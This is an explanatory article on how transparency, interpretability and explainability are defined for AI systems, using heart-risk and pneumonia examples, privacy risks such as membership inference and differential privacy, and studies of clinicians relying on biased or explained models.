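# Transparency, interpretability and explainability of AI systems, and when transparency harms patients

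## What transparency, interpretability, explainability and opacity mean

Transparency, interpretability and explainability describe ways in which people can know how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works and why it produces a particular output. Opacity is the usual word for the lack of such knowledge, and an opaque system is often called a "black box". The terms matter most for machine learning, in which programmers write a training procedure rather than the system's rules. The procedure adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. In medicine, the examples are patients' measurements, scans and diagnoses. Doctors and regulators ask for transparency so that they can find errors before a wrong prediction injures someone. But the parameters can contain information about the patients in the examples, so opening a medical model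 to inspection may compromise their privacy.

Much of the case for disclosure rests on the claim that nobody can interpret or explain a system whose workings are hidden. Whether that is true depends heavily on what "interpret" and "explain" mean, which the literature has not settled. In *GFGE*, a paper on unifying explanation methods, Zhong (2026) found that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably, often because of intuitions specific to their discipline.

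### One prediction, two models

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a person's chance of developing heart disease within ten years from age, systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, starts by adding up a score:

z = −3 + 0.8a + 0.3b + 0.5c

Here a is the person's age above 50, in decades; b is blood pressure above 120, in tens of mmHg; and c is cholesterol above 5, in mmol/L. (The coefficients are invented for the example. Training on patient records would supply real ones.) A second formula squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

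p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 and a cholesterol of 6 has a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1. The score is −3 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 = −1.1, and the probability is 25%. At a blood pressure of 160, the score rises to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. Each additional 10 mmHg multiplies the odds of disease by e^0.3, about 1.35, regardless of age and cholesterol.

A small neural network can do the same job, with two layers of fifty units between the three inputs and the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, replaces a negative total with zero and passes the result on. The network has 2,801 parameters, while the regression has four. Its arithmetic is just as simple, and it may well predict better. But none of its parameters has a meaning comparable to "ten more points of blood pressure multiply the odds by 1.35", because many units together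 determine the effect of blood pressure, which now depends on age and cholesterol.

In the plainest sense, a system is transparent to a person or group if they have information about how the developers built it and how it works. If the developer shows the four coefficients only to a regulator, the model is transparent only to the regulator. A model is interpretable to a person if they can follow how the model itself turns inputs into outputs. A cardiologist who has the formula can do this, but a patient who has forgotten what an exponent is perhaps cannot. A system is explainable if someone can give reasons for its outputs, and those reasons may come from a separate method that doesn't examine the model's inner workings. For example, the hospital could feed the network the same patient with a lower blood pressure, see the estimate fall, and tell the patient that their blood pressure is raising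 their estimated risk. Researchers call an explanation post-hoc if, like this one, it comes after training and from outside the model's own computation. A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or understand how it works.

A model can easily have one of these properties without the others. A company could keep the four-number formula as a trade secret, which would make it opaque to doctors despite its simplicity. The same company could publish all 2,801 weights of the network, and still nobody would understand the model.

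### How authors divide the terms

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton uses interpretability as the broad term for both transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which can convey useful information without revealing the mechanism. Transparency here means that a person understands how the model works, so publishing a model does not by itself make it transparent. Lipton considers transparency at three levels.

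Simulatability requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The heart formula meets this standard. The network needs 2,700 multiplications, which would take a full working day at ten seconds each and yield one prediction and little insight. Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. The 0.3 in the formula seems to measure the strength of the association between blood pressure and disease, but Lipton warns against taking such interpretations at face value. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. Mathematicians can prove that training converges on a unique solution for linear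 models, but they have no comparable guarantee for modern deep networks.

Lipton therefore concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable. No one can simulate a linear model with too many inputs, and one with heavily engineered inputs is no longer decomposable. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree.

Later authors kept the three terms but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the levels, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares readable models and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. It describes algorithmic transparency as the openness of the path from input to output, whereas Lipton applied the term to the learning algorithm. A published neural network is arguably algorithmically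 transparent under the newer definition, because anyone can inspect every multiplication, but not under Lipton's.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel doubts that stepping through calculations is the right test of transparency. Following one input to one output may show little about the rest of the system. For example, the only path a person can trace might be one that ends immediately in an error message. Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency, any of which can exist without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

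The heart formula shows why a hospital might care about the difference. Suppose the formula is public and the code is correct, but the hospital's laboratory reports cholesterol in mg/dL. A cholesterol of 6 mmol/L then arrives as 232, c becomes 227, and the program predicts heart disease with near certainty for almost everyone. This mistake could be found only in the run, not in the formula or the code. Creel describes similar real cases. Cosmologists who ran the same model through two standard software packages discovered coding errors that their field had not noticed, and cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware of balloon-borne telescopes. Creel grants that someone with the weights of a small neural network could trace the response of every neuron, but they would still lack functional transparency because they would not know why the network classified an image correctly.

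*Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the three terms. A method is transparent if its designer can describe and motivate the processes that produce the parameters and the outputs. Interpretability concerns the model together with data, and means presenting some of the model's properties in terms a human can understand. Explainability also depends on the person's goal and knowledge of the field, so a list of influential variables is not yet an explanation. By these definitions, a neural network that fails Lipton's test of simulatability can still be partly transparent. The model itself is transparent because anyone can write down its structure and input-output relation in mathematical terms. Its design often is not, since developers tend to choose the number and size of the layers by rule of thumb, and its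 solution is not fully transparent because it is hard to reproduce.

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) distinguish opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems. In an opaque system, the user cannot see the mechanism, either because a vendor conceals it or because inspecting it would give no insight. In an interpretable system, the user can see, study and understand how the mathematics maps inputs to outputs. Regression is one of their examples, and they think deep networks are unlikely to qualify for most users. A comprehensible system produces symbols, usually words or pictures, that the user can relate to its output, though the system itself may remain opaque. They compare this to a physician, who gives a patient a few high-level indicators but gives colleagues the technical reasoning from test results to diagnosis. With both interpretable and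 comprehensible systems, the user has to assemble the explanation, and users with different backgrounds may assemble different ones.

All of these schemes treat transparency as a property that helps people understand a system. In *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022) instead treat it as a broad principle that applies throughout a system's life. Interpretability and explainability are among the measures that serve it, along with documentation, record-keeping, traceability and audits. This view draws partly on European law, which already treats transparency as a broad duty. When one actor explains the system, another can then interpret it. In a hospital, developers must understand their own system and make it clear to healthcare professionals, who must then make it clear to patients. Doctors can therefore explain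 little to patients about a system that its developers don't understand.

Other papers treat transparency and understanding as nearly the same thing. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines transparency as a human-level understanding of a model's inner workings, which amounts to interpretability. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) also requires that people without a technical background be able to access and understand the internal mechanisms, and it treats interpretability and explainability as two components of transparency. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a proposal for healthcare AI, instead lists the components as interpretability and "understandability". For an intensive-care doctor, interpretability means knowing which characteristics of a patient drove a mortality score, and understandability means knowing how the system operates.

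These terms are used in so many ways that specialists also mix them up. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) credited Lipton with a taxonomy that has explainability at the top, but a footnote added after publication corrects this to interpretability.

For questions about patients, the most useful definitions separate disclosure from understanding, because a disclosure can fail to help a doctor and still help an intruder. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on the training data of language models. In their definitions, a system is transparent when its developer discloses the parameters and lets users observe its other features, such as filters. Interpretability is a passive property, how far humans can directly understand the system's internals. Explainability is an active process of producing reasons, often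 for a model that is not transparent. These definitions leave the recipient rather vague. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) focus on the recipient in *Transparency as Answerability*. They define a system as transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that its structure makes it possible to answer the questions that person has a legitimate reason to ask. They tried the idea on a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, where a rejected candidate, a recruiter and an auditor each need to know different things.

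### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 account gives three reasons why people may not know how a system works. Companies and states keep systems secret, many people lack the technical skill to read them, and some algorithms are too large and complex for even skilled readers to understand. The secret heart formula, the patient who cannot read an exponent and the published network are examples of these, in that order. Disclosure removes the secrecy, but not the lack of skill or the complexity. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (Facchini and Termine) builds on Burrell's account, and *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that the best route to transparency depends on the source of the opacity.

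Burrell's list leaves out at least one ordinary obstacle, lack of time. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose outputs change after an update, describes a clinician who can access the documentation in principle but has no realistic chance of reading it during acute care. It would be strange to call the system transparent to that clinician in that setting, even though the documentation is available.

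Opacity can also be classified by who does not know what a system does and whether anyone could find out. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) calls opacity shallow when the people affected do not know but the institution could find out, standard when the analysts do not know either, and deep when the analysts cannot possibly know. Müller concludes that patients cannot give informed consent to uses of data that nobody can foresee, and that a hospital cannot guarantee anonymity if its own analysts cannot say what someone might infer from the data. This is a reason to doubt that keeping a model closed keeps patients safe, since a hospital that does not understand its model does not know what the outputs reveal.

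How transparent a system is also depends on the purpose of the person asking. Facchini and Termine point out that researchers who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built like a brain might do the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither explains the mechanism.

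Facchini and Termine also divide a machine-learning system into the training sample, the training engine (the procedures that learn from the sample) and the learned model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports Søgaard's related distinction between not knowing why a network gives a certain output and not knowing why training gave its parameters their values. A developer can disclose any of the three components and withhold the rest, and Facchini and Termine list privacy among the reasons for withholding. The heart model's formula is only four numbers, while its training sample is a file of people's blood pressures, ages and diagnoses. A demand for "transparency" that doesn't name the component therefore leaves unclear how much privacy patients would lose.

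### Three readings of the precondition claim

The precondition claim says that nobody can interpret or explain a system unless someone discloses its workings. People who appeal to it may mean that disclosure is necessary for interpretation, necessary for explanation, or sufficient for one or the other. Whether each of these is true depends heavily on the definitions, as the table shows for five works, using "transparency" in each work's own sense.

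| Work | Is transparency necessary for interpretation? | Is it necessary for explanation? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | No; post-hoc interpretation does without it | No | Yes for interpretation, of which it is one form |
| Roscher and colleagues | No, though it can help | Yes for explaining a model, no for explaining its outputs | No; data and knowledge of the field must come in |
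| Doran and colleagues | Yes, by definition | No; an opaque system can emit symbols from which users build explanations | No; the user must also understand the mechanism |
| Kiseleva and colleagues | No; interpretability is a means to transparency | No; explanations are a means to it too | The question does not arise in this form |
| Hohensinner and colleagues | No; a small decision tree is interpretable by design, published or not | No; explanation is often for models that lack it | No; large language models with public weights remain hard to understand |

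If an author equates transparency with interpretability, the claim that interpretation requires transparency is trivially true, because it means only that understanding requires understanding. Doran and colleagues' version is more substantive because it requires that the user can see the mechanism. If interpretability means understanding how the model itself works, that requirement seems almost indisputable.

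Interpreting a model requires knowing how it works, and disclosure is only the usual way to learn this. Suppose the company hides the heart formula but lets doctors enter measurements and read off the probability. A doctor who knows only that the model is a logistic regression enters an imaginary 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 and a cholesterol of 5, and the screen shows 4.74%. Undoing the squeeze with ln(p / (1 − p)) gives a score of −3, the constant in the formula. Making the person ten years older gives 9.98%, a score of −2.2, so a decade of age adds 0.8 to the score. Two more queries give the other two coefficients. The doctor now understands the model completely, although the company has disclosed none of its parameters. Someone did tell the doctor what type of model it was, so there was some disclosure, and no such shortcut works on the network's 2,801 parameters.

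Researchers disagree about whether explanation requires transparency, and the disagreement is not only about terminology. Roscher and colleagues write that "transparency is required to explain a model", but their scheme also allows a scientist to explain a black box's outputs using knowledge of the field. The two statements are compatible if explaining a model and explaining its outputs are different tasks. Creel adds a reason from the philosophy of science for requiring transparency. On mechanistic accounts, explaining something means identifying its parts and the causal relations among them, so observable inputs and outputs alone are not enough. Such accounts make disclosure, or some other way of seeing inside, necessary by definition. The sociologist Elena Esposito takes the opposite position, arguing that explanation does not need transparency.

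The main question is whether a post-hoc explanation has to be true of the model, and how anyone would check. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones. Lipton compares these to admissions decisions that cited "leadership" or "originality" and often disguised discrimination. Brännström and colleagues defend a weaker form of the precondition claim, which seems to withstand this objection. They argue that a truthful explanation is possible only where the system's structure contains the answer to the question. The heart model never receives information about smoking, so no method can truthfully report that it raised a patient's estimate because the patient smokes. This is a condition on the system and does not require anyone to publish anything. However, outsiders may need some access to the system's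 internals, or at least a great many queries, to tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one.

Few authors assert that disclosure is enough, but many people who demand openness appear to assume it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford ask whether anyone can really open black boxes and, if so, whether that would ever be enough. The published heart network already shows that disclosure is not enough for interpretation. Defining "transparency" to include understanding rescues the claim only in name, because by that definition the company that published the weights has not yet made the network transparent.

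### What a model can reveal about its patients

The people discussed so far examine a model to learn how it works. Someone else might examine it to learn about a patient, using methods that depend on what information the model retains from training.

Developers normally split their records into a training set, which determines the parameters, and a test set, which they hold back to see how well the model does on new people. A model that does much better on the training set than on the test set has overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of the people in the training set along with the general pattern. Suppose the hospital trains its network on 200 patients. The network has 2,801 parameters, enough to fit individual patients closely. One of the 200 was a woman who developed heart disease despite unremarkable measurements, and the trained network gives her a risk of 98%. Without her record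 in the training set, it would have given her 30%. A model has memorised a record when its output on that record changes because the record was in the training data. The regression has only four parameters, so it can memorise much less, though one unusual patient in a small group still shifts its coefficients slightly. A model can have a good average score on the test set and still have memorised a few of the training records.

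An outsider may have black-box or white-box access to a model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and see outputs, which may be exact probabilities or only a verdict such as "high risk". With white-box access, they can read the parameters. Someone who holds the whole model can also run it at will, so white-box access usually includes everything black-box access offers. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers can limit and log queries or round the probabilities, but it loses that control once it publishes the model file. For language models, the corresponding terms are closed-weight and open-weight, and Hohensinner and colleagues note that some developers fall in between, disclosing only part of the internals.

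Membership inference means using a model to work out whether its training data included a given person or group. A simple version exploits the gap that overfitting creates. The attacker already has the woman's measurements and knows that she developed heart disease, and calculates the model's loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to that outcome. The model gives 98%, so the loss is 0.02. Without her record in the training data, it would have given 30%, for a loss of 1.2. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the loss is below 0.5 therefore classifies her correctly. Researchers often score such attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen outsider. AUC is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect attack. Because it is an average, it can be low even when the attack identifies a few patients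 almost with certainty.

The attacker must already hold a patient's record, but learning that the record was in the training set can still harm the patient because of what membership implies. If every patient in the set attended an HIV clinic, then learning that someone was in it reveals that person's HIV care. De-identification, the removal of names and other direct identifiers from the records, does not prevent this, because the attacker already knows whose record they hold.

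Model inversion is the use of a model and some known facts about a person to infer an unknown, sensitive fact. With the heart formula, an employer can do this by simple arithmetic if they know that a worker is 60, has a blood pressure of 140 and received a risk estimate of 25%. The estimate corresponds to a score of −1.1, so 0.5c = −1.1 + 3 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.5, which makes c equal to 1 and the worker's cholesterol 6. Real attackers seldom have the exact output, and with less information they can only rank the possible values by likelihood. Unlike membership inference, which uses what the model retained about particular people, inversion can rely entirely on the general pattern that the developers wanted the model to learn, so the worker need not have been among the training patients. A simple model gives no protection, because the employer uses the same four coefficients that let a cardiologist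 understand it.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what training can retain about any one person. The developers cap the influence of each record on the parameters and add calibrated random noise during training, so that the same data could lead to many slightly different models. Write M(D) for the model that results from training on dataset D. Training is differentially private, with a setting called epsilon (ε), if for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results,

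Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

Including or leaving out one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. With ε = 0 the person's record has no effect, and if that holds for everyone the model learns nothing. The factor is about 1.1 with ε = 0.1, 2.7 with ε = 1, and almost 3,000 with ε = 8. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a patient was in the training set, and then studies the finished model, can end up at most 52.5% sure when ε = 0.1, 73% sure when ε = 1, and 99.97% sure when ε = 8. The guarantee at ε = 8 therefore offers almost no protection, although actual attacks may fall well short of the limit. Most training methods used in practice satisfy a slightly looser condition that adds a very small number, delta (δ), to the right-hand side.

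The bound applies to the whole model, so it holds even against someone with white-box access. The developers can publish the training code and the value of ε without weakening it, as long as the random draws stay secret. Differential privacy reduces accuracy, and the loss tends to be largest for small groups of patients, where hiding one person takes more noise relative to the signal. The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's record. If a patient has ten hospital admissions and the developers protect each admission separately at ε = 1, the guarantee for the patient can be as weak as ε = 10. Differential privacy does not limit inferences from the general pattern. Given enough patients, a heart model trained at ε = 0.1 can still link cholesterol to heart disease accurately, and the employer could still use it to work out the cholesterol of a worker who had never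 been to the hospital.

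## A readable pneumonia model, and what people miss when they read models

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on real patients and used logistic regression instead.

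*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares methods for predicting which pneumonia patients will die. One method produced if-then rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home, where their risk is much higher.

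The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern too, but nobody found it by looking inside them. The researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, and were more worried about patterns that no rule had happened to reveal. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix it there by changing just one negative weight to zero or a positive number.

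The usual accuracy test could not have exposed the error. Hospitals had treated the asthmatics in the test set just as intensively as those in the training set, so a model scored better by predicting a low risk for them.

### Curves that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a generalised additive model (GAM). In logistic regression, each input contributes along a straight line, as blood pressure does in the heart formula. A GAM replaces each line with a curve of whatever shape fits the data:

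g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The outcome y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts this probability into a score like the heart formula's z. β₀ is a baseline, and each f is the curve for one input. To work out a prediction, a doctor reads the height of each curve at the patient's value, adds these heights to the baseline and converts the total back into a probability. A risk of 10%, about the average, corresponds to a score of −2.2. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which raises that risk to 23% or more.

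The effect of some inputs depends on the value of others. Cancer, for instance, adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. The team therefore also fitted an extended version, GA2M, which includes terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of inputs. Readers see these terms as heat maps.

The data had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The procedure kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, so the GA2M consists of 56 graphs. The team also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. The table gives the AUC of each model on both problems.

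| Model | Can a doctor read it? | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many small trees, added up) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models were slightly more accurate on pneumonia, so doctors would lose no accuracy by insisting on one. The table has no neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, reports that the new model was as accurate as the best networks the researchers had trained on the pneumonia data years earlier. These results come from records with inputs that are named and meaningful on their own. They are weak evidence about X-rays, where a single pixel means almost nothing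 and a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel.

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in its own graph. Doctors can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a graph does not push the predictions up or down overall, because the team shifts every graph to average zero across the training patients. The graphs also showed two patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The data had no patients in that range, apparently because someone had entered all normal heart rates as zero.

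Even a readable model like this one has limits. A doctor can see from the asthma graph that something is wrong, but cannot get the right value from the data, which include few asthmatics who went without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the curves as causal, since a curve can change when developers add or remove other inputs. The predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, and they cannot say whether this reflects retirement, different treatment of very old patients or an accident of the sample. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, of which they showed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. An error like the asthma rule could easily go unnoticed in a model of that size.

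In a talk on transparent machine learning, Caruana (2017) used this history to argue for a strong version of the precondition claim, that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, is unsafe until a human expert can understand and edit it. The pneumonia case largely supports this, since testing missed the error and people found it by reading the model. Someone with only black-box access could also have found it by entering the same patient with and without asthma and seeing that asthma lowered the estimate. But they would have had to think of checking asthma first, while a reader of the graphs could notice the error without already suspecting it. The case provides little evidence about public disclosure, because only the developers and the doctors they worked with had to read the model, and they could have corrected it without showing it to anyone else.

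### A house-price formula in plain view

Caruana and colleagues were experts looking for errors, whereas most users of a model have a decision to make and only glance at how the model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps such users. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 online participants and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

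Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. The simpler of its two versions was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used eight inputs. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had either the two-input or the eight-input model, with its formula either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions on all but one of the test apartments, so the groups with a model differed almost only in how it was presented. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

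Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. On these, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had evidently understood it. Yet they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box (p = 0.5). Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people would correct a large error by the formula, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, and the formula put it at $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula put it at $1,516,000. People who could see the formula had the information to see why this was too much, but on the invented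 apartment they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with a black box (p = 0.003). The effect was modest, as the published analysis of variance implies that they corrected the price by roughly $37,000 less. On the real apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the prediction, though people with no model made better estimates than people who had one.

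A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they showed some of the 800 participants a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price when there was no message (p < 0.001), but there was no significant difference among participants who were shown the message.

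This fits the researchers' explanation that people were overloaded with information, though they think people in the first two experiments also anchored on their own guesses of the model's prediction. They suggest that designers ask users for an estimate before showing the model, flag unusual cases, and hide the formula until someone asks for it.

The same paper contains a good argument for readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with the trap apartments by reading the coefficients, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula helped the researchers find the model's mistakes, even though it slightly hindered the participants pricing apartments. The participants were laypeople using one model for one task, and the researchers say that results may differ in medicine.

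### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparable test on 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without a model, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from models that the researchers had biased on purpose. One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). About half of the clinicians also received an explanation, a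 heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the prediction depended on.

On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may therefore somewhat reduce the harm from a biased model, but clinicians who saw them were still much less accurate than they were on their own.

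Some of the heatmaps were hard to misread. In a case published by Michigan Engineering, part of the university where the study took place, the heatmap highlighted bone density, a sign of age, in areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. But a heatmap is a post-hoc explanation, the kind that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects for high-stakes decisions. It shows which areas mattered but not how the model used them. The study therefore did not test whether clinicians would catch the bias in a model such as a GAM, whose graph for age would jump at 80.

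Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with an explanation as well, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but accepted half of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes the clinical research as showing that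 almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites one exception, a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The kind of explanation and how experienced the reader is both seem to matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes one experiment in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with comparisons to typical examples, and another in which only less experienced clinicians benefited.

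Clinicians can also err by ignoring good advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring good advice was the more common and more serious error. A warning that makes doctors more suspicious of every prediction could therefore do harm. Hiding the bad predictions doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), researchers showed inaccurate predictions to 125 clinicians and withheld them from another 134. Withholding them reduced the damage to treatment decisions, but the clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment.

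Clinicians may not read the information. Aranovich and Matulionyte (2025) interviewed 12 health professionals in Australia and New Zealand for *Transparency Fallacy*. Most wanted to know that a product uses AI, where it fits into their work and how to use it, and thought other details were more relevant to regulators, researchers or buyers. The title refers to the belief that more information is enough to make clinicians use AI safely.

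### The case for arguing with a model

In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) argue that doctors can still gain a lot from transparent models. Suppose a doctor plans one treatment and a model recommends another. If she can see that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, she can look into this and perhaps learn of a genetic disposition she had overlooked, or she may conclude that the model has made a rare mistake. If the model is a black box with a better record than hers, she has to choose between a treatment that is probably worse and one she cannot justify. She can also learn something from an explanation that helps her treat later patients.

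They accept that a more accurate black box may sometimes be the better choice, and they do not claim that transparency is necessary. They count a post-hoc explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works. A language model that invents plausible justifications for another model's outputs does not qualify. They compare this to a doctor hiring a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions, which should not make anyone trust her more.

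They reply to Jabbour and colleagues that explanations fail when clinicians do not understand them, so developers should design explanations with clinicians and hospitals should train their staff. This is reasonable, but the evidence for training is not encouraging so far. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2026 study in which lessons in AI literacy did not eliminate clinicians' over-reliance on a language model's diagnoses, though they may have reduced it. The doctor in the example also has time to investigate, but emergency doctors often do not.

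Lim and colleagues seem to concede too much when they write that developers can show that a black box is reliable by comparing enough of its outputs with existing data. The pneumonia project is a counterexample, because the existing data contained the pattern that made the models dangerous. Someone has to understand the model, or at least the data, well enough to see that hospitals' past treatment decisions shaped the outcomes.

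### When disclosure leaves people worse off

The worst effect of disclosure described so far is distraction. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) argues that disclosure can do harm even when the information is accurate and people understand it. Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. A company may explain a recommendation mainly so that customers keep using its product, and the explanation can work without being informative. In a 1978 experiment that Weller cites, researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copy machine. 60% of people let them when they gave no reason, 93% when they said they had to make copies, which added no information, and 94% when they said they were in a rush.

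Accurate information can also make a whole group worse off, because each person uses it for their own benefit. Weller's example is Braess' paradox, a traffic puzzle. Six cars drive from s to t, through either u or v. The roads from s to u and from v to t each take 10 minutes for every car on them. The roads from u to t and from s to v each take 50 minutes, plus one minute for every car. The drivers split evenly, three to each route, so every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

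Now all six drivers learn of a back road from u to v, which takes 10 minutes plus one for every car. The first driver to use it needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, so others try it too. The traffic settles with two cars on each of the three possible routes, and everyone needs 92 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching back alone, even though all six would have been better off if none of them had learned of the road.

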